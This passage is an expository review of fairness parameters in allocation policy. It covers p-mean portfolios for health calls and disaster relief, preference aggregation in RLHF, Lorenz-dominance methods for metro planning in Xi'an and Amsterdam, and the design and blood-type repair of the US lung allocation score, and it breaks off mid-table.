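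The bound is far too loose to show how much an error in p matters. With κ = 10 and a difference of 0.1 in p, it allows a shortfall of 2.3 times the largest total that any group could receive. A much tighter limit is possible because the variance of a number confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared length. This means the logarithm of the score rises by at most $(\ln\kappa)^2/8$ per unit of p. With κ = 10, an official whose p is off by 0.1 loses at most about 6% of the best score, provided that all outcomes are positive and within a factor of ten of each other.

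### A cheaper search

Finding V at a new value of p can mean training a policy from scratch, and the line search does this many times for values that never contribute a policy to the list. Kim and colleagues therefore also propose a heuristic with a fixed budget of optimisations, each of which adds a policy:

1. Find the best policies at a very low p and at p = 1.
2. For each pair of neighbouring values, calculate what share of the best score at the upper value the policy from the lower value achieves. Both scores are cheap to obtain by then.
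3. Find the best policy at the midpoint of the pair with the lowest share, and repeat until the budget runs out.

With A, B and C, the first two optimisations return C and A, which happen to be the best pair. The third is wasted because it returns C again, and the fourth returns B. The heuristic finds all three policies in four optimisations instead of six, but it does not guarantee a particular c.

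### Health calls and disaster relief

For the health calls, Kim and colleagues simulated 12 weeks with 2,100 mothers from ARMMAN's records. They had 200 policies to choose from, each trained on a different reward function. A language-model system had written these functions from priorities stated in ordinary language, such as favouring older or poorer mothers. The researchers measured each list by its lowest share of the best score across 1,000 values of p:

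| Policies on the list | p-MeanPortfolio | Its optimisations | Heuristic | Best policies at random values of p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 2 | 0.938 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.929 | 0.589 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 25 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 30 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.635 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 37 | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.647 |
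| 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.667 |

The heuristic runs one optimisation for each policy on its list, so it reaches 0.990 with seven optimisations, while p-MeanPortfolio needs 69 to reach 1.000. The results for the random lists are averages over ten attempts.

A single policy achieves 92.4%, so officials who disagree about p would each lose little by their own standards if they accepted it. As with the pharmacies, the choice of policy still matters to the people affected. Kim and colleagues show a list of three policies, built for a target of only c = 0.6, that favour different age and education groups.

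In the invented disaster-relief case, an agency distributes aid in several rounds to 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, which differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. If a cluster gets less than it needs, its need has a 30% chance of growing. The 10,000 candidate policies follow priorities such as lowest income first or largest population first, mixtures of these, or random orders. Each cluster counts equally, although the smallest has 36 residents and the largest 2,782.

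Here the choice of p matters more. With one policy, p-MeanPortfolio secures 70.6%, with two 90.4%, with four 99.8% and with five 100%. Random policies reach 53% with one and 63% with five. The heuristic reaches 88.5% with one policy and 92.1% with two, but does not improve with three, four or five. It does better than p-MeanPortfolio with one policy because of its starting value, $p_0$. Both methods then use only the best policy at $p_0$, but the heuristic always sets $p_0$ as if the target were 0.9, which puts $p_0$ close to the egalitarian end.

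Kim and colleagues present the heuristic as an alternative when computing power is scarce. In these two cases, however, it could save little computing time, because once the researchers had simulated the average outcomes of all 200 calling policies, they could find the best one at any p with a short calculation. Checking 1,000 values of p would take a computer very little time. The heuristic is more useful when every new p requires new training.

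### The taxi anomaly

The taxi case does require such training. A taxi on a grid of 36 squares carries one passenger at a time and serves four routes, some easier than others. Each route is a group and earns 30 points for each completed trip. Kim and colleagues score each run first and train the policies with a method from Fan and colleagues.

| Policies on the list | p-MeanPortfolio | Its optimisations | Heuristic | Best policies at random values of p |
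|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 17 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 118 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The list of eight policies does worse than the list of three. It reaches 0.87, below the 0.9 that the researchers had built it to guarantee. They attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies.

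Such an error could spread through the line search, which stops as soon as the current policy reaches a share c of V(b). If training at b goes badly, the measured V(b) is too low, so the search stops too far up and leaves a better policy off the list. The theorem assumes that this never happens. The figure of 0.99 compares the list only with the best policies found in training, which may be worse than the best possible.

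### What the lists have not shown

The health and disaster lists also depend on which policies were available. Developers trained the 200 calling policies to favour particular groups of mothers, not to maximise a p-mean. A policy trained directly for Nash welfare might outperform all 200, so a share of 1.000 could overstate how good the list is.

Such training is possible without experimenting on real people. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) learned policies for a chosen alpha from a fixed set of past records. In one test, the records came from an agent moving at random through four rooms with three goals. The utilitarian policy headed for the nearest goal and earned a total of 0.086. The Nash policy visited all three goals almost equally and earned 0.082, about 5% less.

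There is also no evidence that a portfolio helped anyone choose. The health experiment was a secondary analysis of records from January 2022, and no mother got or missed a call because of it. Kim and colleagues say that portfolios help decision-makers understand their options, but they didn't test this with ARMMAN's staff. A fair test would give some staff a portfolio and others a single recommended policy, then compare what they chose and whether they could explain why.

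### Language models and people who disagree

Developers of language models also have to combine the wishes of people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers with a high predicted reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling everyone's choices amounts to a rule for combining preferences, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

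This implicit rule isn't necessarily utilitarian. Suppose three people mildly prefer answer A and pick it 75% of the time, while a fourth strongly prefers answer B and picks A 1% of the time. A wins 56.5% of the comparisons, but B has the higher total utility under the usual statistical model, which infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. If all four people instead picked A 56.5% of the time, the pooled result would be the same, but A would have the higher total utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that pooled comparisons therefore can't exactly identify the utilitarian optimum, a standard goal. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that standard training doesn't in general reach that optimum.

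Other researchers chose the rule explicitly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learned several reward models and maximised the lowest reward, which is egalitarian welfare. In a small test, a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text, and the trained model produced text that was both. The two wishes are easy to reconcile, so the test says little about harder conflicts. In the same year, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a family with one parameter t:

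$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t r_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of group i. The score approaches the lowest reward as t falls towards minus infinity, equals the average at t = 0, and approaches the highest reward as t rises towards infinity. For negative t it is a Kolm function, so it responds to absolute gaps between rewards. A developer still has to choose t before training. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) keeps the utilitarian sum and defends it with a theorem by Harsanyi.

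Some recent work compares rules or varies the parameter. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when an AI tool should ask its user for more information, does not fix a value of alpha, and it scores realised outcomes before averaging them. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained a small language model to predict answers to international opinion surveys, treating each country as a group. They combined the countries' rewards using the minimum, the average, the maximum, or an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries for which the model has performed badly so far.

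The differences were mostly small. In one set of runs, the average distance between the model's predictions and a country's answers (0 is a perfect match) was 0.05 under every rule except the maximum, and 0.06 for the worst-matched country. Under the maximum, these distances were 0.03 and 0.07. Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, which had the highest average score (0.61) in the ranking task they favour. But plain averaging scored slightly higher for the worst-served country in that task, at 0.47 compared with 0.45. They acknowledge that the survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy all the countries at once.

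*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) varied the parameter at an earlier stage, when a developer decides whose feedback to collect. An AI system guessed the preferences of many simulated people, and the developer could replace 20% of the guesses with true answers. Each person's utility was the accuracy of their labels. Lowering p from 1 to −5 raised the average utility of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. When the developer also gave double weight to a designated group, the same change raised that average by 1.16 to 1.54 points, because lowering p directed some of the true answers back to people outside the group.

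The effect was small partly because the utilities were already close together. In the African dataset, the average was 0.82 and the worst-represented tenth averaged 0.77. Ding and colleagues also added 0.5 to every utility before scoring. As a result, even at p = −5, a small gain at 0.77 counts only 1.25 times as much as the same gain at 0.82, rather than 1.44 times.

The effect was even smaller after training. On two of the datasets, the models' scores on each measure differed by at most 0.13 points across four welfare settings. Choosing feedback by the paper's method instead of at random raised scores by at least 0.37 points. A developer with similar data would gain more from improving how they select feedback than from debating the value of p.

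## Metro lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam: removing unequal options first

A portfolio covers one family of welfare functions. An official who hasn't chosen a family could look through the whole Pareto frontier instead, but it may contain far too many policies to review. Suppose a planner makes ten decisions. The first gives 1 point to one of two groups, the second gives 2 points, the third 4, and so on up to 512. All 1,024 possible policies give out 1,023 points in total, so none dominates another and all of them are on the frontier. Two of them split the points almost equally, and two others give everything to one group.

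In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to argue that planners seldom need the whole frontier. When outcomes belong to different groups of people, some policies on the frontier are too unequal to be worth considering. They apply a stricter test that removes many of these policies before planners see the options.

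### Comparing running totals

Economists call the test Lorenz dominance, after the curve they use to show how unequally a population shares its income. For each policy, sort the groups' outcomes from lowest to highest and add them up one at a time:

$$T_k = u_{(1)} + u_{(2)} + \dots + u_{(k)}$$

The first running total is the lowest outcome, and the last is the sum of all the outcomes. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if none of its running totals is lower than the other's and at least one is higher. The Lorenz front is the set of policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates.

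Michailidis and colleagues show two transport lines that start from the same place. These are the trips each line serves out of every 10,000 that a group wants to make:

| Line | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Lowest | Two lowest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 61 | 47 | 47 | 99 | 160 |
| Second | 33 | 63 | 50 | 33 | 83 | 146 |

Both lines pass the Pareto test, because group 1 does better with the first line and the other two groups do slightly better with the second. But the second line fails the Lorenz test, because all three running totals are higher for the first.

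In the example with ten decisions, the Lorenz test removes all but two of the 1,024 policies. It removes none of the earlier policies A = (16, 1), B = (9, 4) and C = (5, 5), because each step towards equality raises the lowest outcome but reduces the total. In Example 2, where a resource produces four times as much for the first group, the test removes only the divisions that give that group less than 20%, which leaves infinitely many. The test is therefore most useful where more equality reduces the total little or not at all. Where equality does reduce the total, the official still has to make the choice that a fairness parameter is supposed to settle.

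A welfare function agrees with every Lorenz comparison if it treats all groups alike and never falls when a group gains or when a better-off group gives something to a worse-off one without reversing their order. If one policy's running totals are all at least as high as another's, its outcomes can be reached from the other's through such gains and transfers, apart from the order of the groups. None of these changes lowers the score, so the first policy scores at least as high. Conversely, if every function that meets the three conditions scores the first policy at least as high, its running totals must all be at least as high, because each running total is itself such a function.

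All p-means with p at most 1 qualify, and so do Kolm functions. Gini functions qualify if they never give a better-off rank more weight than a worse-off one. A policy that fails the Lorenz test therefore can't be the only best policy at any alpha of zero or more. The test also avoids the problem with zero, because adding a constant to every outcome raises both policies' running totals equally.

But Hooker and Williams's threshold rule doesn't qualify, because its score can fall when a richer group gives something to a poorer one. An analyst who runs the Lorenz test first could therefore remove the policy that scores highest under this rule.

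The condition that all groups count alike may matter more for transport. Suppose one line serves 8% of trips from the poorest areas and 4% from the richest, while another serves 5% and 8%. The second Lorenz-dominates the first, with running totals of 5 and 13 against 4 and 12, so the test would remove the first line even if the city wanted to help its poorest areas most. To keep that line, the analyst would have to weight the areas before running the test, and someone would have to choose the weights.

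### Planning a line in two cities

Michailidis and colleagues tested their method on a simulated planning task. A computer draws one transport line across a map divided into square cells, starting from a fixed cell and moving to a neighbouring cell each time. After each step, it receives a separate reward for each group, equal to the additional share of that group's travel demand that the line serves. Each group consists of areas with similar house prices, and the number of groups ranges from two to ten.

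The map of Xi'an has 841 cells, and a metro line can take up to 20 steps. Travel demand there comes from a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones. The map of Amsterdam has 1,645 smaller cells, and a line can take up to ten steps. Michailidis and colleagues had no phone data for Amsterdam, so they estimated demand from a general formula for how often people visit places at different distances.

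Their method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN), trains a single neural network to produce many different policies. The network takes the current cell, the number of steps left and a target result for each group, and returns the next move. Training repeats four steps:

1. Store complete runs, with the result that each group actually got.
2. Train the network to imitate the moves in the stored runs, given the results that followed.
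3. Take the results of a run on the current Lorenz front, raise them by a random amount, and ask the network to reach this new target.
4. Add the new runs to the store, and discard those furthest from the Lorenz front. Runs that are too similar to others get a penalty, so that the store stays varied.

The main comparison is with an older method, Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), which works the same way but keeps runs near the Pareto frontier. In Xi'an, PCN produced fewer than ten policies with two or three groups but more than sixty with ten groups. LCN produced fewer than ten policies however many groups there were.

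Three measures compare the quality of these lists. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the listed policies match or exceed, so it rewards good results and variety. Expected utility takes many possible sets of weights for the groups, finds the best listed policy for each, and averages the scores. Sen welfare multiplies a policy's total by 1 minus its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all groups get the same. All the scores below are normalised, and higher is better:

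| City and number of groups | Hypervolume, PCN / LCN | Expected utility, PCN / LCN | Sen welfare, PCN / LCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, 2 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| Xi'an, 6 | 0.56 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.87 |
| Xi'an, 10 | 0.00 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.81 |
| Amsterdam, 2 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Amsterdam, 6 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.49 / 0.66 |
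| Amsterdam, 10 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.50 | 0.22 / 0.62 |

LCN leads in Sen welfare, as expected, because that measure favors the kind of policy LCN searches for. With many groups, it also leads in the other two measures. Every policy on the Lorenz front is also on the Pareto frontier, so a complete Pareto list could never score lower on either measure. PCN must therefore have failed to find good policies within its 30,000 training steps. This is a practical reason to search a smaller set, but it doesn't show that officials would be better off with fewer options. The training limit also hurt a third method, GPI-LS, which scored far lower in Xi'an. In its original experiments, on larger problems, GPI-LS had trained for more than 200,000 steps.

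In Amsterdam, every method had a hypervolume of zero with five or more groups, probably because a ten-step line is too short to reach all the groups and every policy leaves at least one with nothing. If so, every line would score zero on both egalitarian and Nash welfare, and neither measure could help an official choose.

The number of groups also affects how equal the lines look. LCN's policies for Amsterdam had a Gini coefficient of 0.03 with two groups and 0.57 with ten. These coefficients are for different lines, but using two large groups can also hide large differences between neighbourhoods in the same group.

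The Lorenz test can keep very unequal policies. For example, it can't rank (8, 0) against (3, 4), because the first has the higher total and the second has the higher minimum. Michailidis and colleagues consider (8, 0) undesirable, so they tried two variants that keep runs close to a single reference point. In one variant, the reference point is the highest total found so far, divided equally among the groups. In the other, it is the average of the runs on the Lorenz front.

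With ten groups, the equal-division variant had an expected utility of 0.92 in both cities, far above LCN's 0.38 and 0.50, but its list for Xi'an was almost as long as PCN's. The averaging variant kept its list short, but its expected utility was only 0.22 in Xi'an and 0.36 in Amsterdam.

The variants also add a value judgement to the Lorenz test. Someone with an alpha below about 0.16 prefers (8, 0) to (3, 4), so steering the search away from (8, 0) overrides that preference. Many officials would agree with doing so, but the choice is now part of the training method, where they are unlikely to notice it.

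### Does λ bring the parameter back?

Officials who find the Lorenz test too strict can loosen it with a parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. The λ-Lorenz test replaces the k-th running total with

$$u_{(k)} + (1-\lambda)\left(u_{(1)} + \dots + u_{(k-1)}\right)$$

At λ = 0, this is the ordinary Lorenz test. At λ = 1, it compares the policies' lowest outcomes, then their second-lowest, and so on. Michailidis and colleagues prove that raising λ never removes a policy from the list, and that every list lies between the Lorenz front and the Pareto front.

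The list at λ = 1 can still be shorter than the Pareto frontier. The outcomes (4, 2) and (1, 3) both pass the Pareto test, but sorting the values within each from lowest to highest gives (2, 4) and (1, 3), and (1, 3) then fails because it is lower in both positions. Even at its loosest setting, the λ-Lorenz test treats the groups as interchangeable, so a city that wants to favour its poorest areas can't do so by raising λ.

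For the two transport lines, the switching value is λ = 0.875. The second line stays off the list unless λ is above that value, in which case both lines are on it. So λ is a new parameter that someone has to set, and unlike alpha, it can't be simply interpreted as an exchange rate.

A mistake in λ does less harm because λ only decides which policies officials see. Setting λ too high makes the list longer, but setting it to zero still keeps every policy that is uniquely best at some alpha. An official who accepts the three conditions behind the Lorenz test could do without the policies that a higher λ adds, and so has little reason to raise it except to see options with advantages that the groups' outcomes don't capture, such as a cheaper route.

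### Many weightings of a Gini function

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep the welfare function but learn policies for many versions of it. They use the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the outcomes from lowest to highest and gives each rank a weight:

$$G(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_N > 0$$

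The weights add up to 1. Equal weights give utilitarian welfare, and putting all the weight on the lowest outcome gives egalitarian welfare. Policy A is best when the worse-off group's weight is below 0.7, B when it is between 0.7 and 0.8, and C when it is above 0.8. With ten groups, an official would have to choose nine independent weights, which is harder than choosing one alpha.

Siddique and colleagues train one network that takes the weights as an input, so an official can change them after training. The convex coverage set contains every policy that is best for some ordinary weighted sum of the outcomes, like the one Boston used for its school schedules. Their main theorem shows that, for any Gini weights, this set contains a policy that maximises the Gini function. A learning method can therefore search this set and ignore the rest of the frontier.

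The theorem applies only when policies can choose at random. Suppose the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With a weight of 0.8 on the lower outcome, (4, 4) scores 4 and the others score 2. But no ordinary weighted sum selects (4, 4), because one of the other two always scores at least 5. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) would give each group an expected outcome of 5, but like the earlier lotteries, it equalizes only the expectations.

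Siddique and colleagues tested three versions of their method on simulations of wildlife conservation, resource gathering and online advertising, with two, three and seven objectives. Two of the versions keep a record of what each group has received, which a fair policy may need, as in the robot taxi example. Their methods had the highest Gini welfare in all three simulations, but the competing methods weren't trained to maximise it, so this mainly shows that the training worked. The version that makes random choices and remembers past rewards generally did best.

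The new methods didn't shorten the lists of policies. In the advertising task, they produced between 48 and 52 policies on average, compared with between 41 and 52 for the older methods. Siddique and colleagues treat a higher number as a sign of diversity, which is reasonable if a computer picks the policy from stated weights, but a committee that has to read the list might prefer a shorter one.

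### How people read long lists

Large sets of options are common in this kind of work. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) survey methods for helping people choose. They report that problems with five objectives typically have hundreds of options, and warn that comparing trade-offs can be overwhelming even with three or four objectives.

Several experiments support the concern about long lists, though none tested policies that affect different groups. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), people were less accurate at finding the best design among 8 or 16 options than among 2. Some of that drop is due to chance, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and about 6% of the time with 16. A formula also determined which design was "best", so a participant with different priorities would have been counted as wrong.

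*Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) gave people between 4 and 24 options. Longer lists made them feel more overwhelmed and confused, but very short lists reduced satisfaction because they were less likely to include something people liked. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), people looked at alternative analyses of the same data. Seeing nine instead of three changed their conclusions somewhat but took more mental effort, and each extra analysis helped less than the one before. These results suggest that PCN's sixty lines are too many, but they don't establish that LCN's shorter lists are the right length.

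Better displays can help people compare policies. A parallel coordinates plot, a common choice, has a vertical axis for each objective and a line for each policy that crosses every axis at that policy's outcome. *Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* found that these plots helped people understand trade-offs better than a plain table did. But Osika and colleagues show that the plots become cluttered when there are many policies. The main alternative, a separate scatter plot for each pair of objectives, would need 45 plots for ten groups. Osika and colleagues also cite an experiment in *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) that found a limit on how many dimensions people can consider at once. If there is such a limit, removing policies solves only part of the problem, because each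 metro line on a list of eight still has ten outcomes.

Another approach is clustering, in which a computer groups similar policies so that officials can start with one from each group. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated submarine that balances the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it. Two policies with nearly the same results can send it in opposite directions, which would matter a lot if one route crossed another country's waters. Two metro lines could likewise serve similar shares of every group's trips but run through different neighbourhoods. The paper offers a tool that flags such pairs of policies, and people then decide whether the difference matters.

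Most of these tools were not designed for public decision-makers. Osika and colleagues note that the tools usually assume expert users, and that few researchers have studied what a city council would need. Oral et al. (2023), in *From Information to Choice*, reviewed 88 visualisation tools and found that few take account of users' preferences or help users work them out.

That gap matters because people often form their preferences while comparing options, as Cibulski (2024) argues in *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*. If an analyst removes the unequal policies first, officials may never consider why someone might want one of them. The λ-Lorenz test could help if it were part of the display rather than the training. Officials could start with the Lorenz front and raise λ to see which policies come back, without having to agree on a value.

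## Lung transplants in the United States: a committee chooses from the trade-off curve

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for donated lungs in the United States. To design the current rules, one of its committees looked at a curve of waiting-list deaths against the distance that lungs travel, chose a point on the curve, and built a scoring formula around that point. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit, ran the OPTN during this work.

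### The score and its weights

Until March 2023, the network sorted patients into classes, partly by whether their hospital was within a fixed distance of the donor's. A very sick patient just outside the boundary could rank below a much healthier one just inside it. The new rules give every patient a composite allocation score instead. Each patient has a rating between 0 and 1 on several attributes, and the score adds up the ratings after multiplying each by a weight. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, lists the weights:

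| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant (next year) | 25 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant (five years) | 25 |
| Under 18 | 20 |
| Placement efficiency (short, easy transport) | 10 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 |
| Immune system that rejects many donors | 5 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 |
| Has been a living organ donor | 5 |

Suppose a lung becomes available near a patient rated 0.2 for urgency and 1 for placement. A second patient is sicker and further away, rated 0.5 for urgency and 0.3 for placement. The two are equal in everything else. The second patient leads by 7.5 points on urgency and trails by 7 on placement, so that patient's hospital gets the first offer. If the placement weight were 11 instead of 10, the nearer patient would come first.

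These weights apply to features of individual patients, so they are not fairness parameters like alpha, which is used to compare outcomes across groups. Nobody can tell from a placement weight of 10 how many people will die waiting, because each transplant changes who is still on the list when the next lung arrives. But the committee faced the same problem as an official choosing alpha. Its members disagreed about priorities, and few people could say in advance which weights they favored.

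### Why trial and error was slow

To predict the effects of a set of weights, committees rely on simulators from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the country's transplant data. A simulator replays the arrival of past patients and donors, offers each organ to patients in ranked order and predicts whether the hospital will accept it. Committees used to pick a few options, wait for the results, discuss them and pick again. Developing an earlier set of kidney rules took a decade and well over 30 simulated options (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2024, *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*). More recently, SRTR received a request for kidney simulations on 28 March 2023 and delivered its report on 11 July.

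Thirty options are a small fraction of the possible combinations of weights. Even if the three biological attributes share one weight, there are 53,130 ways to set six weights in steps of five so that they add up to 100. A committee that disliked a result often couldn't tell which weight to change, or whether any change would help.

### Outcomes first, weights second

Researchers at MIT and UNOS reversed the order. The committee would debate the outcomes it wanted, and a computer would look for weights that produced them. The team included Bertsimas and Trichakis, two of the researchers behind the price of fairness. Papalexopoulos and colleagues describe three steps:

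1. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and ran a simulator 20 times on each. Each run allocated 3,326 lungs among 6,546 patients, using records from 2009 to 2011, and produced 47 outcomes, such as deaths, transport distances and gaps between groups.
2. They fitted a simple formula for each outcome that predicts it from the weights. On test data, the formulas explained between 85% and 99% of the variation in the simulated outcomes.
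3. A user picks one outcome to minimise and sets limits on others. An optimiser finds the best weights according to the formulas, and the simulator then checks the result.

If w is the set of weights, $f_i(w)$ the predicted value of outcome i, and $b_i$ the limit on it, the third step is

$$\min_{w}\; f_j(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(w)\le b_i\ \text{ for every other outcome } i$$

An outcome that should be high, such as the transplant rate for children, enters with a minus sign. The optimiser runs in seconds because it uses the formulas instead of the simulator. If no weights meet all the limits, it returns weights that miss them by the smallest total amount.

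UNOS received the method as a dashboard, which works much like the spreadsheet of school schedules in San Francisco. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks for the fewest total deaths, with a median transport distance of at most 200 nautical miles and at least as many transplants for young children as under the old rules. The resulting policy cuts simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932 and meets both limits.

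The optimiser put weight only on placement, being under 18, and the two survival measures. Patients who are hard to match got no extra points because the user had set no target for them. Choosing outcomes first therefore still requires a value judgement about which outcomes to include, and a group that nobody thinks of can lose its priority by accident.

### The bend in the curve

The committee's hardest question was how far lungs should travel. Sharing lungs over a wider area helps them reach the sickest patients, but it requires more flights and more of the surgeons' time, and a long journey can damage the organ.

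The researchers minimised waiting-list deaths while gradually raising the limit on the median distance. They fixed the weight for children at 20%, gave the two survival measures equal weight as the committee had asked, and didn't let gaps between blood types or height groups grow. Deaths fell substantially as the placement weight came down from 40% to about 10%, where the median distance was about 175 nautical miles. Below 10%, lungs travelled further but few more patients survived. The trade-off curve bent in about the same place when the researchers measured transport by cost or by the share of lungs that had to fly.

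A bend like this makes agreement easier because people who weigh miles against deaths quite differently can all choose it. Suppose that ten extra miles avert eight deaths before the bend and one death after it. Anyone who would accept the extra miles to avert eight deaths, but not to avert one, would choose the bend. A committee member could reasonably accept them to avert a single death, and would then choose a point past the bend. The curve shows the miles and deaths that result from each choice, but not whether the committee should stop at the bend.

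SRTR ran its own simulations with patients from 2018 and 2019, and the final round compared placement weights of 10%, 15% and 20%. The results supported 10% over the two higher values. The round didn't include a weight below 10%, so the results couldn't confirm that a lower weight would have gained little.

The committee chose 10%, and it also followed the analysis on two other weights. For the weight given to children, the researchers looked for the lowest transplant rate for children that any policy with that weight could produce. A weight of 10% was enough to maintain the existing rate for children under 12, and the rate levelled off at weights between 15% and 20%. An informal UNOS analysis had suggested 30%, so the committee's choice of 20% freed ten points for other purposes.

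The researchers compared transplant rates by blood type across their 10,000 random policies. More weight on biological disadvantages helped patients with blood type O, who can take lungs only from type O donors, but a very high weight widened the gaps between blood types. The committee used this finding to justify a low weight of 5% for blood type.

The researchers expected the new score to reduce waiting-list deaths by about 20%, or 118 over two years. In SRTR's simulation, deaths fell by about 40%, from 435 to 260, as the committee's chair reported in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021). The counts aren't directly comparable because the two simulations used different patients. The OPTN's board approved the score in December 2021, and it took effect on 9 March 2023.

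Papalexopoulos and colleagues credit their method with turning a potentially contentious debate into a civil one based on evidence. This is plausible, but it is their own judgement, and no other committee worked on the same question without the dashboard to provide a comparison.

### The blood-type error

The first monitoring report compared the three months before the change with the three months after it. Transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type rose. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%. They also waited longer than other patients and were sicker by the time they got a lung.

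SRTR's simulation had predicted the opposite. When its staff looked for the reason in July 2023, they found that the simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Many of the extra transplants it predicted for type O patients were therefore ones that no surgeon would perform.

The mistake mattered because the new rules had removed a protection for type O patients. Anyone can receive a type O lung, but the old rules generally offered lungs first to patients with the donor's exact blood type. Type O patients received 86.3% of type O lungs under the old rules, but only 67.5% under the new score.

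Type O patients were supposed to get extra points instead, but they got very few. If x is the share of donors whose blood type is incompatible with the patient's, the rating was

$$\frac{100^{x}-1}{99}$$

This curve rises slowly at first and reaches 1 only for a patient who can't accept any donor. Type O patients can't accept about half of donors, so their rating was 0.091. Multiplied by the weight of 5, that gave them 0.455 points out of 100. The committee chose a weight of 5%, but the shape of the curve reduced its effect for these patients to less than a tenth of that, which people debating only the weights would have missed.

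The committee changed the curve to repair the score, but kept the weight. It considered 11 alternatives, using a corrected simulator from the MIT team and an SRTR analysis that re-sorted recent lists of patients. Swanner gives the points and estimated median distances for the four finalists. Type AB patients, who can accept donors of any blood type, get no points under any of the four.

| Curve | Type O | Type B | Type A | Median distance (nautical miles) |
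|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from March 2023 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 359 (actual) |
| Original range, straight line | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.70 | 399 |
| Original range, gentle curve | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 408 |
| Full range, straight line | 5.00 | 3.83 | 1.40 | 467 |
| Full range, gentle curve (adopted) | 5.00 | 2.24 | 0.30 | 409 |

The adopted curve gives type O patients the full five points without the extra travel of the straight line. Much of the apparent increase from 359 to 409 miles may come from the estimation method, since even the second finalist, which hardly changes the points, has an estimate of 408 miles. The analysis assumed that hospitals would accept lungs at the same place in the re-sorted list as before, however far away the donor was.

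The OPTN corrected the points quickly, allowing two weeks for public comment, and the new points took effect on 27 September 2023. But SRTR had published the faulty results in May 2021, more than two years before anyone found the error. SRTR's updated simulator wasn't publicly available when the MIT and UNOS team did its work, which made outside checks harder. The high accuracy of the team's formulas doesn't protect against this kind of mistake, because it measures how closely they match a simulator's output, including any errors.

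In *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) criticise SRTR's older public simulator as a black box that outsiders can't substantially change. Their replacement has separate modules for the allocation rules, hospitals' decisions and patients' health, so researchers can inspect or replace one at a time. It reproduces the rules of 2017 to 2019, but they have yet to add a module for the composite score.

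### Who gained from the repair

In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) compared adult patients in the six and a half months before and after the repair. After adjusting for urgency, height, hospital and other differences, they found that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%). Type O patients still had the lowest rate of any blood type.

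They also estimated what would have happened to the patients of the first period if the new points had applied from the start, with the same total number of transplants. Deaths include patients who left the list because they had become too ill:

| Blood type | Patients | Transplants, old / new points | Deaths, old / new points |
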